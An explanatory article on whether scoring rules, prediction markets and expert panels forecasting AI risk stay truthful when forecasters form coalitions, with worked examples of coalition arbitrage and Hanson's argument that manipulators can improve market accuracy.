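# Are prediction markets on AI risk robust to coordinated traders who pool their beliefs?

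## How AI forecasts are paid for, and what a coalition of forecasters is

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company releases a new AI model by June, and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the release is 60% likely will pay up to 60 cents for it, and onlookers read the market price as a forecast. Forecasting tournaments and expert panels involve no trading. Each participant states a probability, which the organisers can score once the outcome is known. All three now cover AI, with questions ranging from which company has the best model to whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

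The sponsor, who pays for the forecasts and wants to use them, needs people to report what they really think. A well-chosen payment formula gets honest reports from a forecaster who acts alone, but getting them from a group that agrees on its answers is harder.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the stated probability and what then happened. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who reports the probability p receives

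1 − (x − p)²

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Certainty earns 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. A report of 50% earns 0.75 either way.

Take a forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance. An honest report pays 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it does not, so the forecaster expects 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. Exaggerating to 90% lifts the first payment to 0.99 but cuts the second to 0.19, and the expected payment falls to 0.75. Retreating to 50% also gives 0.75. In general a forecaster who believes q and reports p expects

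1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

and only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when p equals q and costs the forecaster money otherwise. A rule is strictly proper when, as in this case, reporting one's true belief is the only way to maximise one's own expected payment.

The result assumes that the forecaster cares only about the expected payment, and not, for example, about how the published forecast might affect a share price. It also applies to one forecaster at a time, so it doesn't protect the sponsor against two people who agree on their reports beforehand and split the total. Theorems published since the 1980s show that such people can earn more than they would by reporting honestly, whatever the outcome.

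The logarithmic score, the other common strictly proper rule, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The forecasting website Metaculus uses it. According to the site's *Scores FAQ*, a forecast of 100% on the right answer scores 0, and a forecast of 0% scores minus infinity. Because users found it odd to receive only negative numbers, Metaculus shows two scores derived from the logarithm. The Baseline score compares a forecaster with chance, and the Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered.

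Tournaments add another step by converting scores into prize money. Before changing its formula in 2024, Metaculus recalculated how several candidate methods would have divided the prize pools of past tournaments, and found that they gave different shares to the top few people. Converting scores into prizes can remove the incentive for honest reporting that a proper score creates. Nuño Sempere and a co-author point out that if only the top few forecasters win a prize, the aim becomes to finish among them rather than to be accurate, and that these aims differ more when there are fewer questions. For example, a forecaster in tenth place with one question left has a better chance of a prize if they gamble on an extreme answer than if they report their honest 60%.

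### Market scoring rules and order books

A sponsor who pays a full score to each of a hundred forecasters may buy the same information a hundred times. The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule avoids this by using a single public probability that anyone may change. The sponsor pays each trader the new report's score minus the previous report's score. With the quadratic rule, a trader who moves the probability from 50% to 70% gains 0.16 if the event happens and loses 0.24 if it does not. When the payments are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, so the sponsor pays the final score minus the opening one. In this example, that total is at most 0.25 however many people trade.

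Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, applies the same idea to the logarithmic score and presents it as a shop that sells shares. A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and a No share pays $1 if it does not. When traders hold y Yes shares and n No shares, the automated market maker computes a cost function

C(y, n) = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and charges each buyer the increase in C that the purchase causes. The price of the next small amount of Yes is e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the forecast.

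With b at $100 and an opening price of 50 cents, a trader who wants to push the forecast to 80% must buy about 139 Yes shares for about $92. The trader makes $47 if the event happens and loses the $92 if it does not. These amounts equal b times the change in the logarithmic score, 100 ln(0.8/0.5) and 100 ln(0.2/0.5), so the market pays traders as the scoring rule would. The parameter b sets both the market's liquidity and the sponsor's risk. In a market with two outcomes that opens at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b ln 2, or about $69 in this example. Doubling b doubles both this maximum loss and the cost of moving the price.

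An order book needs no sponsor because traders post their own offers to buy and sell, and the exchange matches them. If one person will pay 60 cents for Yes and another will pay 40 cents for No, the exchange holds the dollar and pays it to whoever is right. Before fees, one trader's gain is another's loss. A trade happens only when somebody takes the other side, so a quiet market can have a wide gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell.

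Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest venues for AI questions, are order books. Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, has rules on how members enter orders, which orders take priority and what market makers must do. The odds-tracking site DeFi Rate warns traders on both platforms about the spread between bids and asks in *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026). Neither exchange sets its prices with a market scoring rule, although the economist Spyros Galanis, in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), uses that rule in an experiment and describes it as the mechanism behind such platforms. Manifold, where users bet a play currency called mana (Ṁ), comes closer, with an automated market maker from the same mathematical family running alongside users' own limit orders. Metaculus has scores and prizes but no trading.

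Expert panels are surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes one, known as LEAP, that puts monthly questions to computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. Its experts include technical staff at leading AI companies. How far the coalition theorems apply to a panel depends on whether its members' pay rises with their scores. The big exchanges do not use a scoring rule to set payments.

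### What people forecast about AI, and with how much money

The busiest AI markets are on which company or model is ahead. Every month Polymarket lists a market on which company will have the best model, and settles it using the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' comparisons of their answers. According to DeFi Rate, these monthly markets drew about $202 million in trading volume between August 2025 and October 2026, with a peak of $36.3 million in December 2025 and $4.2 million in October 2026. Kalshi's version lists models instead of companies and drew about $12 million over the same fifteen months, though the two exchanges count volume slightly differently. In October 2026 none of the models Kalshi had listed won, so every contract settled at zero. Polymarket also has a longer contract that runs to the end of 2026. Its rules, given in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has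 best AI model end of 2026?*, break a final tie by alphabetical order of company name.

These sums are small by the exchanges' standards. Fortune (2026) put trading on the football World Cup at $24.2 billion on Kalshi by 14 July, including more than $1.2 billion on who would win. Trading on the winner alone was about six times the total for fifteen months of best-model markets on Polymarket.

Markets on release dates are also popular. Polymarket Explorer's *Google Gemini Parlay* lists volumes of $1.24 million on whether Anthropic would release Claude 5 by 30 June 2026 and $1.21 million on whether it would release a Claude Mythos model by 9 June. Employees may know such dates in advance. Traders also bet on business questions, and by early November 2026 they had put $319,365 into Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* in under three months.

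Markets on whether a company will stop training for safety reasons are more closely related to AI risk. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* contract pays $1 if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind pauses training, development or any other AI research for that reason. According to the copy of the market page in Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*, it attracted $27,258 between December 2024 and late February 2026. That is slightly more than the $25,000 position at which a single member becomes accountable to the exchange under Kalshi's terms. The rules bar employees of the four companies and anyone with material non-public information. They don't specify what counts as a pause, and one user complained that companies hold models back over safety worries all the time. Interest in the subject has since grown. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket announced a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI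 training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) presented that figure to investors as a warning about chip stocks, so the price in such a market can matter to people who never trade in it.

Hardly any money is traded on questions about serious AI accidents. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, on damage above $100 million within the year, stood at 25%, with 26 traders and about Ṁ3,000 of play-money volume. In October 2025, Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* had 71 traders and implied a 71% chance of such a loss, or of 100 deaths, by the end of 2030. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* has a similar threshold. Its community forecast was 80% in January 2025, from 136 people, and still 80% nine months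 later, from 141.

Questions about catastrophe are even rarer. Of 24 questions on a June 2026 page of AI questions at Metaculus, two were about catastrophe, and the others covered topics such as chips, benchmarks, revenue and employment. Nobody who bets Yes on human extinction can be alive to collect, so the price in such a market works more like an opinion poll, as a LessWrong user explained in Scrooge McDuck's Shortform. Manifold hosts a number of these markets anyway. The most active one in Ihor Kendiukhov's survey, *AI Doom Markets*, is about how AI would kill everyone if it did.

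The panels are therefore the main source of numbers on the gravest risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP's survey of May and June. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster, a person with an exceptional forecasting record, gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. Experts also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Their median estimate was 10% if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow.

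### Coalitions, and what they could damage

A coalition is a group of forecasters or traders who coordinate their reports or trades and can share the proceeds. Its members may do two different things when they talk, and much of the dispute over coalitions depends on which one people have in mind.

Members of a coalition may pool information. For example, suppose two forecasters both start at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Each then finds an independent piece of evidence that doubles the odds to 2 to 1, so each reports 67%, and the average is also 67%. If they share their evidence, the odds double twice, to 4 to 1, and both should report 80%. If they had both read the same memo instead, the evidence would count only once and 67% would be right. A sponsor who sees only two reports of 67% can't tell whether the evidence was independent or shared.

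They may instead average their opinions. If one member believes 40% and another 80%, they can agree to both report 60%, even though neither has learned anything or changed their mind.

Markets can pool information among strangers as well. A trader who sees the price rise can infer that somebody has good news, revise their own estimate, and trade in turn. Galanis cites theoretical work by Michael Ostrovsky showing that for a broad class of contracts this process ends with everyone's information in the price, if the traders reason well enough. People often don't reason that well. In 664 experimental markets that Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth analysed, prices reflected nearly all the public information but less than half of what traders knew privately. A coalition whose members talk freely could pool more of their private information than that.

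Three links between traders matter most for AI questions. Colleagues at an AI company may share inside knowledge. Rocket Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four accounts made a total of over $13,000 when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Forecasters who depend on the same funder may share an interest in what number is published. People who consult the same AI model, or let it trade for them, may share its mistakes. Since May 2026, the brokerage Robinhood has let customers connect AI agents to their accounts. A shared model can make many accounts trade alike without any agreement among their owners, which can produce some of the effects of a coalition.

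A coalition can make the forecast less accurate, raise the amount the sponsor pays, hide disagreement, and keep a ranking from separating good forecasters from bad ones. It can do some of these without the others. When the pair who believe 40% and 80% both report 60%, the average doesn't change, so a sponsor who uses only the average gets the same forecast. But under the quadratic rule, the sponsor pays more for it whether or not the event happens. The sponsor also never learns that the two disagreed, and can't tell from identical reports which forecaster to trust next time. On a panel, this would hide a gap like the one between LEAP's experts and the public. In an order book, no sponsor pays the traders, so whatever a coalition gains comes from the other traders.

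Some argue that coalitions defeat these mechanisms, because members can secure a higher total payment whatever the outcome, and a go-between can organise them and keep the extra money. Others argue that markets withstand coalitions, because anyone who trades against a group that pushes a price away from the evidence profits, while a group that trades on its pooled information makes the price more accurate.

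## The case that coalitions defeat truthful payment

In a survey of methods for combining expert opinions, the decision theorist Simon French noticed that under the quadratic rule, forecasters who disagree can collect more money in total, whatever the outcome, if they first agree on a single number and all report it. Later papers date this observation to either 1983 or 1985. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) cites a University of Manchester report from 1983. Others cite *Bayesian Statistics 2*, a conference volume published in 1985 with papers from a September 1983 meeting (Goldstein, 1988).

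### Three forecasters who all report 60%

Neyman and Roughgarden illustrate the point with three forecasters who believe that an event has a 40%, a 50% and a 90% chance. The quadratic rule, 1 − (x − p)², pays them these amounts:

| Report | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Total for the three honest reports | 2.38 | 1.78 |
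| Total for three reports of 60% | 2.52 | 1.92 |

The mean of the three beliefs is 60%. If all three members report 60%, the group gains 0.14 whether or not the event happens. This extra payment is the coalition's surplus.

To see why it is the same in both outcomes, call the beliefs p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_c, and call their mean m. If the event happens, each honest forecaster falls short of the maximum payment by (1 − pᵢ)², while c forecasters who report m fall short by c(1 − m)² in total. The squares of any set of numbers add up to more than c times the square of their mean, and the difference is the sum of squared deviations from the mean. The coalition therefore saves

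Σ(1 − pᵢ)² − c(1 − m)² = Σ(pᵢ − m)²

If the event does not happen, the two shortfalls are Σpᵢ² and cm², and the difference is again Σ(pᵢ − m)². In the example this is 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.14. The surplus divided by the number of members is the variance of their beliefs.

A higher total gives the forecasters a reason to join only if they share the money. Because the rule is strictly proper, each of the three expects a lower individual payment from reporting 60% than from reporting honestly. The first forecaster's expected payment falls from 0.76 to 0.72, the second's from 0.75 to 0.74 and the third's from 0.91 to 0.82.

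Suppose the three forecasters agree that each will end up with what an honest report would have earned, plus a third of the surplus, or about 0.047. If the event happens, the sponsor pays each of them 0.84, and the other two together pay 0.197 to the forecaster who believed 90%, who ends up with 1.037 instead of 0.99. If the event does not happen, the sponsor pays each of them 0.64, and the same forecaster pays the others 0.403 and keeps 0.237 instead of 0.19. All three are better off in both outcomes than if they had reported honestly. Even a very cautious person should accept this deal, since it requires only preferring more money to less. No deal is necessary when one person owns all the accounts or one firm collects all the payments.

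SangIn Chun and Ross Shachter named the phenomenon arbitrage in a paper they presented in 2011. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) defines it as a coalition earning strictly more in every outcome than its members would have earned by reporting honestly. *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) also counts it as arbitrage when the coalition earns at least as much as it would have by honest reporting in every outcome and more in at least one. Neyman and Roughgarden use this second definition.

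Coalition arbitrage differs from arbitrage in finance, which usually means a profit without risk. Under the logarithmic rule, every score is negative. Two forecasters who believe 1% and 20% and report honestly score −6.21 in total if the event happens and −0.23 if it does not. If both report 4.8%, they score −6.08 or −0.10. This improves their total by about 0.135 either way, but they still do badly if the event happens.

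### Why every strictly proper rule has this weakness

According to Freeman and colleagues, French showed that the observation holds for every concave scoring rule, not only the quadratic one. Under a concave rule, the payment for an average report is higher than the average of the payments for the separate reports, whatever the outcome. The logarithmic rule is also concave, but some strictly proper rules are not. Chun and Shachter proved that for events with two outcomes, whenever the members of a coalition disagree, any strictly proper rule, concave or not, will pay them more for some common report than for honest ones.

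Their proof is easiest to follow on a graph that plots expected payment against the forecaster's belief, from 0 to 1. Each report earns one amount if the event happens and another if it does not, so its expected payment is a straight line. The line runs from the payment if the event does not happen, at belief 0, to the payment if it does, at belief 1.

The curve G(p) gives the expected payment of someone who believes p and reports it. Since only a truthful report maximizes expected payment, the line for a report r touches the curve at r and runs below it everywhere else. Each line is therefore a tangent to G, and G is strictly convex, meaning that its slope increases from left to right. For the quadratic rule, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p). The tangent at 40% runs from 0.84 at the left edge to 0.64 at the right, which are the two payments in the first row of the table above.

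The average of the coalition members' tangents is another straight line, L, whose heights at the two edges are the average payments for honest reports. Each tangent lies below G except at the point where it touches. If the members disagree, their tangents touch G at different points, so L lies strictly below G everywhere.

The slope of L is the average of the members' slopes. Chun and Shachter assume that G is smooth, so its slope passes through every value between the lowest and the highest of these. There is therefore exactly one report q, somewhere between the lowest and highest beliefs, at which G has the same slope as L:

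G′(q) = (1/c) Σ G′(pᵢ)

The tangent to G at q is parallel to L. It touches G at q, so it lies above L there, and because the lines are parallel, it lies above L by the same amount at both edges. If every member reports q, the average payment therefore rises by that amount whether or not the event happens. When some members have more money at stake than others, the same argument works with weighted averages.

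For the quadratic rule, G′(p) = 2p − 1, so averaging the slopes means averaging the probabilities. For the logarithmic rule, G′(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds, so the coalition averages its members' log-odds. In the example the odds are 2 to 3, 1 to 1 and 9 to 1. They multiply to 6, and the cube root of 6 is about 1.82, so the common report is 64.5% instead of 60%. The surplus under this rule is

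−c ln(g₁ + g₀)

where g₁ is the geometric mean of the members' probabilities that the event will happen and g₀ is the geometric mean of their probabilities that it will not. These add up to less than 1 unless everyone agrees, so the surplus is positive. For the three forecasters it is about 0.40.

The spherical rule, which is not concave, shows why the general proof was needed. It pays the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared reported probabilities. Chun and Shachter give an example with two members who believe 10% and 40%. If both report the mean, 25%, and the event happens, together they earn less than they would have by reporting honestly. If both report 27.5%, they earn more than by reporting honestly, whether or not the event happens.

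Some AI questions, such as which company will have the best model, have more than two possible answers. Chun and Shachter extend their result to such questions for concave rules and for the spherical rule, and Neyman and Roughgarden say they cover further cases in separate work. A sponsor who pays each forecaster by applying a strictly proper scoring rule to that person's report alone therefore cannot avoid the problem by switching to another such rule. The known remedies make each payment depend on other people's reports too.

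### What disagreement about AI risk is worth to a coalition

A coalition gains nothing when its members agree. Under the quadratic scoring rule, its gain grows with the square of the distance between their beliefs. Chun and Shachter point out that a pair who believe 20% and 80% gain nine times as much by both reporting 50% as a pair who believe 40% and 60%.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe vary unusually widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares how two groups answered nearly the same question about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 AI researchers who answered in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. In a self-selected audience at a Harvard event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. *The AI Risk Spectrum*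 (2025) reports individual estimates of extinction risk from effectively zero to 99.9%.

Other published gaps are less directly comparable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, with its expert panel's 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. The events and deadlines differ, so part of the gap may not be disagreement. Experts on the same panel can also differ widely on capabilities. In 2025, a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Events have since overtaken that question.

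The formulas give the surplus for pairs of forecasters with beliefs like these:

| Beliefs | Common report, quadratic | Surplus, quadratic | Common report, logarithmic | Surplus, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 20% | 10.5% | 0.018 | 4.8% | 0.135 |
| 2% and 25% | 13.5% | 0.026 | 7.6% | 0.149 |
| 5% and 50% | 27.5% | 0.101 | 18.7% | 0.331 |
| 30% and 81% | 55.5% | 0.130 | 57.5% | 0.307 |
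| 1% and 99% | 50% | 0.480 | 50% | 3.229 |

The two rules measure payments in different units, so the columns can't be compared directly. Suppose that a sponsor pays $1,000 for a perfect quadratic score. The pair who believe 1% and 20% would earn about $380 between them for honest reports if the catastrophe happened and $1,960 if it did not. By coordinating, they would add $18 to either amount. (This assumes a catastrophe short of extinction.)

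The pair gains $18 by coordinating, which is small, but so is the rule's reward for honesty in this range. A forecaster who believes 20% and reports 1% expects to lose only $36 (0.19² × $1,000), twice the pair's gain. The sponsor can't fix this by paying more for accuracy, because doubling the payments also doubles the gain from coordinating.

The logarithmic rule, unlike the quadratic rule, gives larger gains to coalitions whose members disagree about rare events. Under the quadratic rule, only the distance between the two beliefs matters, so a pair who believe 1% and 20% gain the same amount as a pair who believe 40.5% and 59.5%. Under the logarithmic rule, the first pair gain almost four times as much as the second. Most questions about AI catastrophe concern events that many forecasters consider unlikely, and Metaculus builds its scoring on the logarithmic rule.

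### Whether members would join and be honest with each other

To find the right common report, a coalition has to learn what its members believe. The sponsor had the same problem, and members might lie to each other to get a bigger share. In the doctoral thesis *Strictly proper mechanisms with cooperating players*, Chun (2011) concludes that anyone offered a place in a coalition should take it. Chun also finds that, under some simple assumptions, honesty inside the coalition is an equilibrium, meaning that no member gains by lying while the others tell the truth.

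Chun and Shachter assume that the sponsor uses the quadratic rule, that the coalition reports the average of its members' stated beliefs, and that members divide the surplus in proportion to their stakes. They also assume that each member expects the average of the other members' beliefs to equal his or her own.

For example, a coalition of three members with equal stakes pays each member the quadratic score of the belief they reported, plus a third of the surplus. A member who misstates their belief by an amount d expects to lose d² in score. The lie also makes the group look more divided, which increases the surplus, but the liar's share of that increase is only 2d²/9 on average, so honesty pays better.

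Much depends on the last assumption, however. If the forecaster who believes 90% already knows that the others believe 40% and 50%, claiming 100% lowers their expected score by 0.01 but gains them about 0.022 from the larger surplus. Chun and Shachter consider their assumption reasonable for people who believe in the wisdom of crowds, but members who know which side of the group they are on have a reason to exaggerate. A coalition doesn't need the assumption if its members already know each other's views or its organiser can see their notes.

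Chun and Shachter are not surprised that a mechanism can keep individuals honest but fail against groups. They compare it with a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder who acts alone does best by bidding what the item is worth to them, but bidders gain by forming a ring and holding their bids down, and such rings are hard to detect and even harder to prove.

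Forecasters may have even better opportunities to coordinate, because organisers often put them together deliberately. Freeman and colleagues cite the Good Judgment Project, which won a US government forecasting competition and had its forecasters talk in small groups before giving their probabilities. Discussion can make forecasts more accurate, but it also lets a group agree on what to report.

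A sponsor can't tell from the reports alone whether a group has pooled its information or merely averaged its opinions. Three forecasters might all report 60% in either case, but their reports are honest and earn no surplus only if the discussion has convinced all three that 60% is right.

### What the sponsor loses

The most obvious loss is information about how much the experts disagree. Chun and Shachter warn that a coalition earns its surplus by reducing the variation among its reports, which gives a false appearance of consensus. Freeman and colleagues add that the sponsor may then put too much confidence in the combined forecast. Neyman and Roughgarden note that a sponsor who knew about the disagreement might have asked more experts. Knowing about disagreement matters a great deal for AI risk. A panel whose members all believe 10% and a panel split between 1% and 20% have almost the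 same mean, but only the second gives the sponsor a reason to find out what the members disagree about.

Chun and Shachter point out that the sponsor can still recover the mean belief if it uses the quadratic rule and the coalition reports its exact mean. This exception also holds for weighted averages if the coalition uses the same weights as the sponsor.

It does not extend to other ways of combining forecasts. In the first example, the honest median is 50% and the coordinated median is 60%. This matters for the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose headline figures are medians. A sponsor who gave the third forecaster twice as much weight as each of the others would get a weighted average of 67.5% from the honest reports, but would get 60% from the coordinated reports whatever the weights.

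The coalition doesn't have to report the mean, either. With a common report r, it earns at least as much as honest reports would if

3(1 − (1 − r)²) ≥ 2.38 and 3(1 − r²) ≥ 1.78

Neyman and Roughgarden calculate that any r from about 54.6% to 63.7% satisfies both conditions. Within that range, a higher report earns more if the event happens and less if it does not, so a coalition that wants a high published number can choose 63% and still be sure of earning more in total than it would by reporting honestly. The range widens if members accept some risk. Neyman and Roughgarden define expected arbitrage as a case where every member expects the coalition's total to rise, based on their own belief. For these three forecasters, any common report from about 53.0% to 69.4% meets that weaker test.

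The reports do not have to be identical either. Suppose the three report 50%, 60% and 70%. They earn 2.50 if the event happens and 1.90 if it does not, 0.12 more in either case than honest reports would earn. They keep most of the surplus and still appear to disagree, so a sponsor who checks only for matching answers will not catch them.

Coordination also makes individual track records less informative. If the event happens, honest reports score 0.64, 0.75 and 0.99, and the sponsor learns something about whom to trust next time. When everyone reports 60%, all three score 0.84. Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, points out that the sponsor then cannot tell which experts forecast best or have the most useful information. One event is little evidence of anybody's skill, but a coalition that coordinates on every question can prevent the sponsor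 from ever ranking its members. The weaker forecasters also get a better record than they deserve. For AI catastrophes, where few questions resolve and good track records are scarce, this could do more damage than the extra payments.

Edwards warns that collusion could increase the sponsor's costs, perhaps without limit. Whether there is a limit depends on the scoring rule. Under the quadratic rule, on the scale used here, the surplus can't exceed 0.25 per member. It reaches that level when half of the coalition is certain that the event will happen and the other half is certain that it won't. Honest reports would then earn an average of 0.5, and coordinated reports of 50% would earn 0.75. Under the logarithmic rule, the surplus has no ceiling, because it keeps growing as the members' beliefs approach 0% and 100%. But sites that use this rule often restrict how extreme a forecast can be,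 as Freeman and colleagues note, and this caps the surplus.

Some payment schemes protect the sponsor's budget by making forecasters compete for a fixed sum. In the simplest version, each forecaster receives their own score minus the average score of all participants, so the payments add up to zero. Metaculus's Peer score makes a similar comparison. Chun and Shachter show that a coalition can still gain under such a scheme, as long as it does not include everybody. If the three forecasters from the example compete against two outsiders, their scores still rise by 0.14 in total, but so does the average subtracted from everyone's score. The coalition keeps two-fifths of the 0.14, or 0.056, which the two outsiders lose between them.

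The most profitable coalition in a large contest of this kind controls half the stakes, because a larger one has too few outsiders left to take money from. The coalition gains at the expense of honest forecasters who work alone, and Chun and Shachter expect this to make those forecasters less willing to take part.

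## The case that markets withstand coordinated traders

Traders in a prediction market can make money by noticing that a coalition is misreporting its beliefs, whereas nobody outside the coalition can do so when it misreports to a panel. Economists who defend prediction markets rely on this difference.

### Why a manipulator attracts informed traders

In the Cato Institute's July 2026 podcast *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, Hanson argues that a speculative market "feeds on manipulation". He divides traders into wolves, who trade because they know something, and sheep, who trade for some other reason, such as saving for retirement. Wolves make no money on average from each other, so they go where the sheep are. A manipulator, who trades to move the price, is a sheep because the manipulator's orders carry no information about the event. When wolves expect more manipulators, more wolves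 trade, and they work harder to find things out.

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) formalizes this argument by adapting a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In a simplified version, a contract pays $1 for every point that a new AI model scores on a benchmark. Traders expect a score of 50, with a standard deviation of 10, so the contract is worth $50, give or take $10.

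Some traders pay for research and learn the true value. Others place uninformed orders, unrelated to the value, whose total has a standard deviation of 100 contracts. Market makers see only the sum of all orders and set the price at their best estimate of the value given that sum. A large sum might come from good news or from uninformed orders, so they move the price only part of the way toward the value that good news would imply.

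Call the standard deviation of the value s and that of the uninformed orders u. If N traders know the true value, each expects to earn

s × u / ((N + 1)√N)

and the price misses the true value by a typical amount of

s / √(N + 1)

The amount of noise, u, affects the informed traders' profit but not the error in the price. When u doubles, they can double their orders without revealing more of what they know, so the price stays as accurate as before and they earn twice as much.

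The manipulator now enters, with a target price t and an extra loss of w(p − t)² when the price ends up at p. Only the manipulator knows t, but everyone knows w, which measures how badly the manipulator wants to hit the target, and everyone knows the average target, t̄. Market makers therefore expect a certain amount of manipulative buying and subtract it. The manipulator's actual order differs from what they expect by

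w(t − t̄) / (1 + wλ)

where λ is the rise in price for each extra contract bought. Only the gap between the true target and the average one matters, which is why Hanson and Oprea find that the mean target has no effect on prices. The unpredictable part of the order works like extra noise.

Suppose that this part doubles the standard deviation of the uninformed orders, that research costs $220, and that traders keep paying for it as long as each of them can expect to recover the cost:

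| | Without the manipulator | With the manipulator |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of uninformed orders | 100 contracts | 200 contracts |
| Traders who pay for research | 2 | 3 |
| Expected profit of each, before the cost of research | $236 | $289 |
| Typical error of the price | $5.77 | $5.00 |

Without the manipulator, a third researcher would cut everyone's profit to $144, so nobody else joins. With the manipulator, a third researcher can make money, and the price becomes more accurate. The full model is more general. An early draft, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), already let traders choose how much effort to put into research and allowed for some irrational trading. The published title is more cautious, with "can aid" in place of "increase".

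The result holds on average over all the targets a manipulator might have. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson concedes that a particular order can still move a particular price. In the post's example, a manipulator who buys 173 more contracts than expected, a typical surprise, raises the price by $3.75. One reader asked how a market could resist manipulators yet respond to an insider with real information, and the answer in the comments was that the two can't be distinguished after the fact. Someone who looks up the price of one AI contract on one day therefore gets less protection than the average suggests.

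### What the model assumes about money and knowledge

Hanson and Oprea explicitly assume that traders are risk-neutral (they care only about expected profit), have no budget constraints, and pay no transaction costs. They also assume that there is one manipulator, and that everybody knows how strongly that manipulator wants to move the price. A critic who quoted these assumptions on Overcoming Bias complained that an unlimited budget is the best case, and that a convincing model would use typical budgets.

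The budget assumption is crucial because the informed traders must be able to double their orders when the noise doubles. If they run out of money first, some of the manipulator's effect remains in the price. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008), a survey of research on how trades move prices, criticizes Kyle's original model on similar grounds and recommends replacing the insider's "infinite bank" with a limited trading size.

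The model can treat a group that acts together as a single manipulator, but only if others know how much the group wants to move the price. They are less likely to know this about a coalition than about a lone trader, because ten accounts that secretly work for one AI company look like ten separate traders. Market makers who underestimate the company's determination to raise the price will discount too little of its buying, and the price will be too high on average.

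Trading data from real markets fit part of the model. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (2022) used a method based on Kyle's model to identify traders whose orders added significant information to the price. Everyone else's combined orders looked like noise. Galanis describes research on field markets in which informed traders were a small minority, and markets with some informed traders made better forecasts than markets with none. That supports Hanson's view that a few wolves keep prices accurate, but it also means that accuracy can depend on whether a handful of informed traders take part.

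### Why profit-seeking traders end up revealing what they know

A coalition with no outside stake in the price might still hide information for a while. It could push the price the wrong way, wait for others to follow, and then profit by correcting the price. *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (Ghoneim and Williamson, 2012) shows that traders in a market scoring rule can be relied on to always report honestly only under restrictive conditions. For example, each trader must report just once, in an order fixed beforehand.

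In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (2012), Michael Ostrovsky asked whether the final price would be right even if traders bluffed along the way. He assumed that a limited number of risk-neutral traders take turns, with no limit on how many turns they get before the market closes. They share a common prior, so they start from the same probabilities and differ only because of what each has learned since. For contracts he calls separable, Ostrovsky proved that in every equilibrium the price approaches the value the traders would give the contract if they pooled all their information. The result holds for both market scoring rules and a version of Kyle's model.

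Two contracts on AI releases show what "separable" means. Suppose two companies each have an independent 50% chance of releasing a model in June, and one employee at each company knows that company's plans and trades in the market.

Contract A pays $1 if both companies release a model, so it opens at 25 cents. If the first employee knows their company will release one, the contract is worth 50 cents to them, and they buy. If they know it won't, the contract is worth nothing, and they sell. The second employee can work out the first company's plans from the price, and then knows exactly what the contract is worth.

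Contract B pays $1 if exactly one of the two companies releases a model, so it opens at 50 cents. An employee at either company who knows whether their own company will release a model still sees a 50% chance of a payout, because the contract pays only if the other company does the opposite. Neither employee has a reason to trade, so the price stays at 50 cents even though together they know the answer.

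A contract is separable if traders can't get stuck like this. Galanis's informal definition is that no combination of prior probabilities and price leaves every trader expecting the contract to be worth exactly that price while its value is still uncertain. Contract A is separable and contract B is not, but traders don't always get stuck on contract B. If the second company had an 80% chance of a release, the first employee would value the contract at either 20 or 80 cents and would trade. Ostrovsky proved only that every non-separable contract has some prior and some equilibrium in which information stays out of the price.

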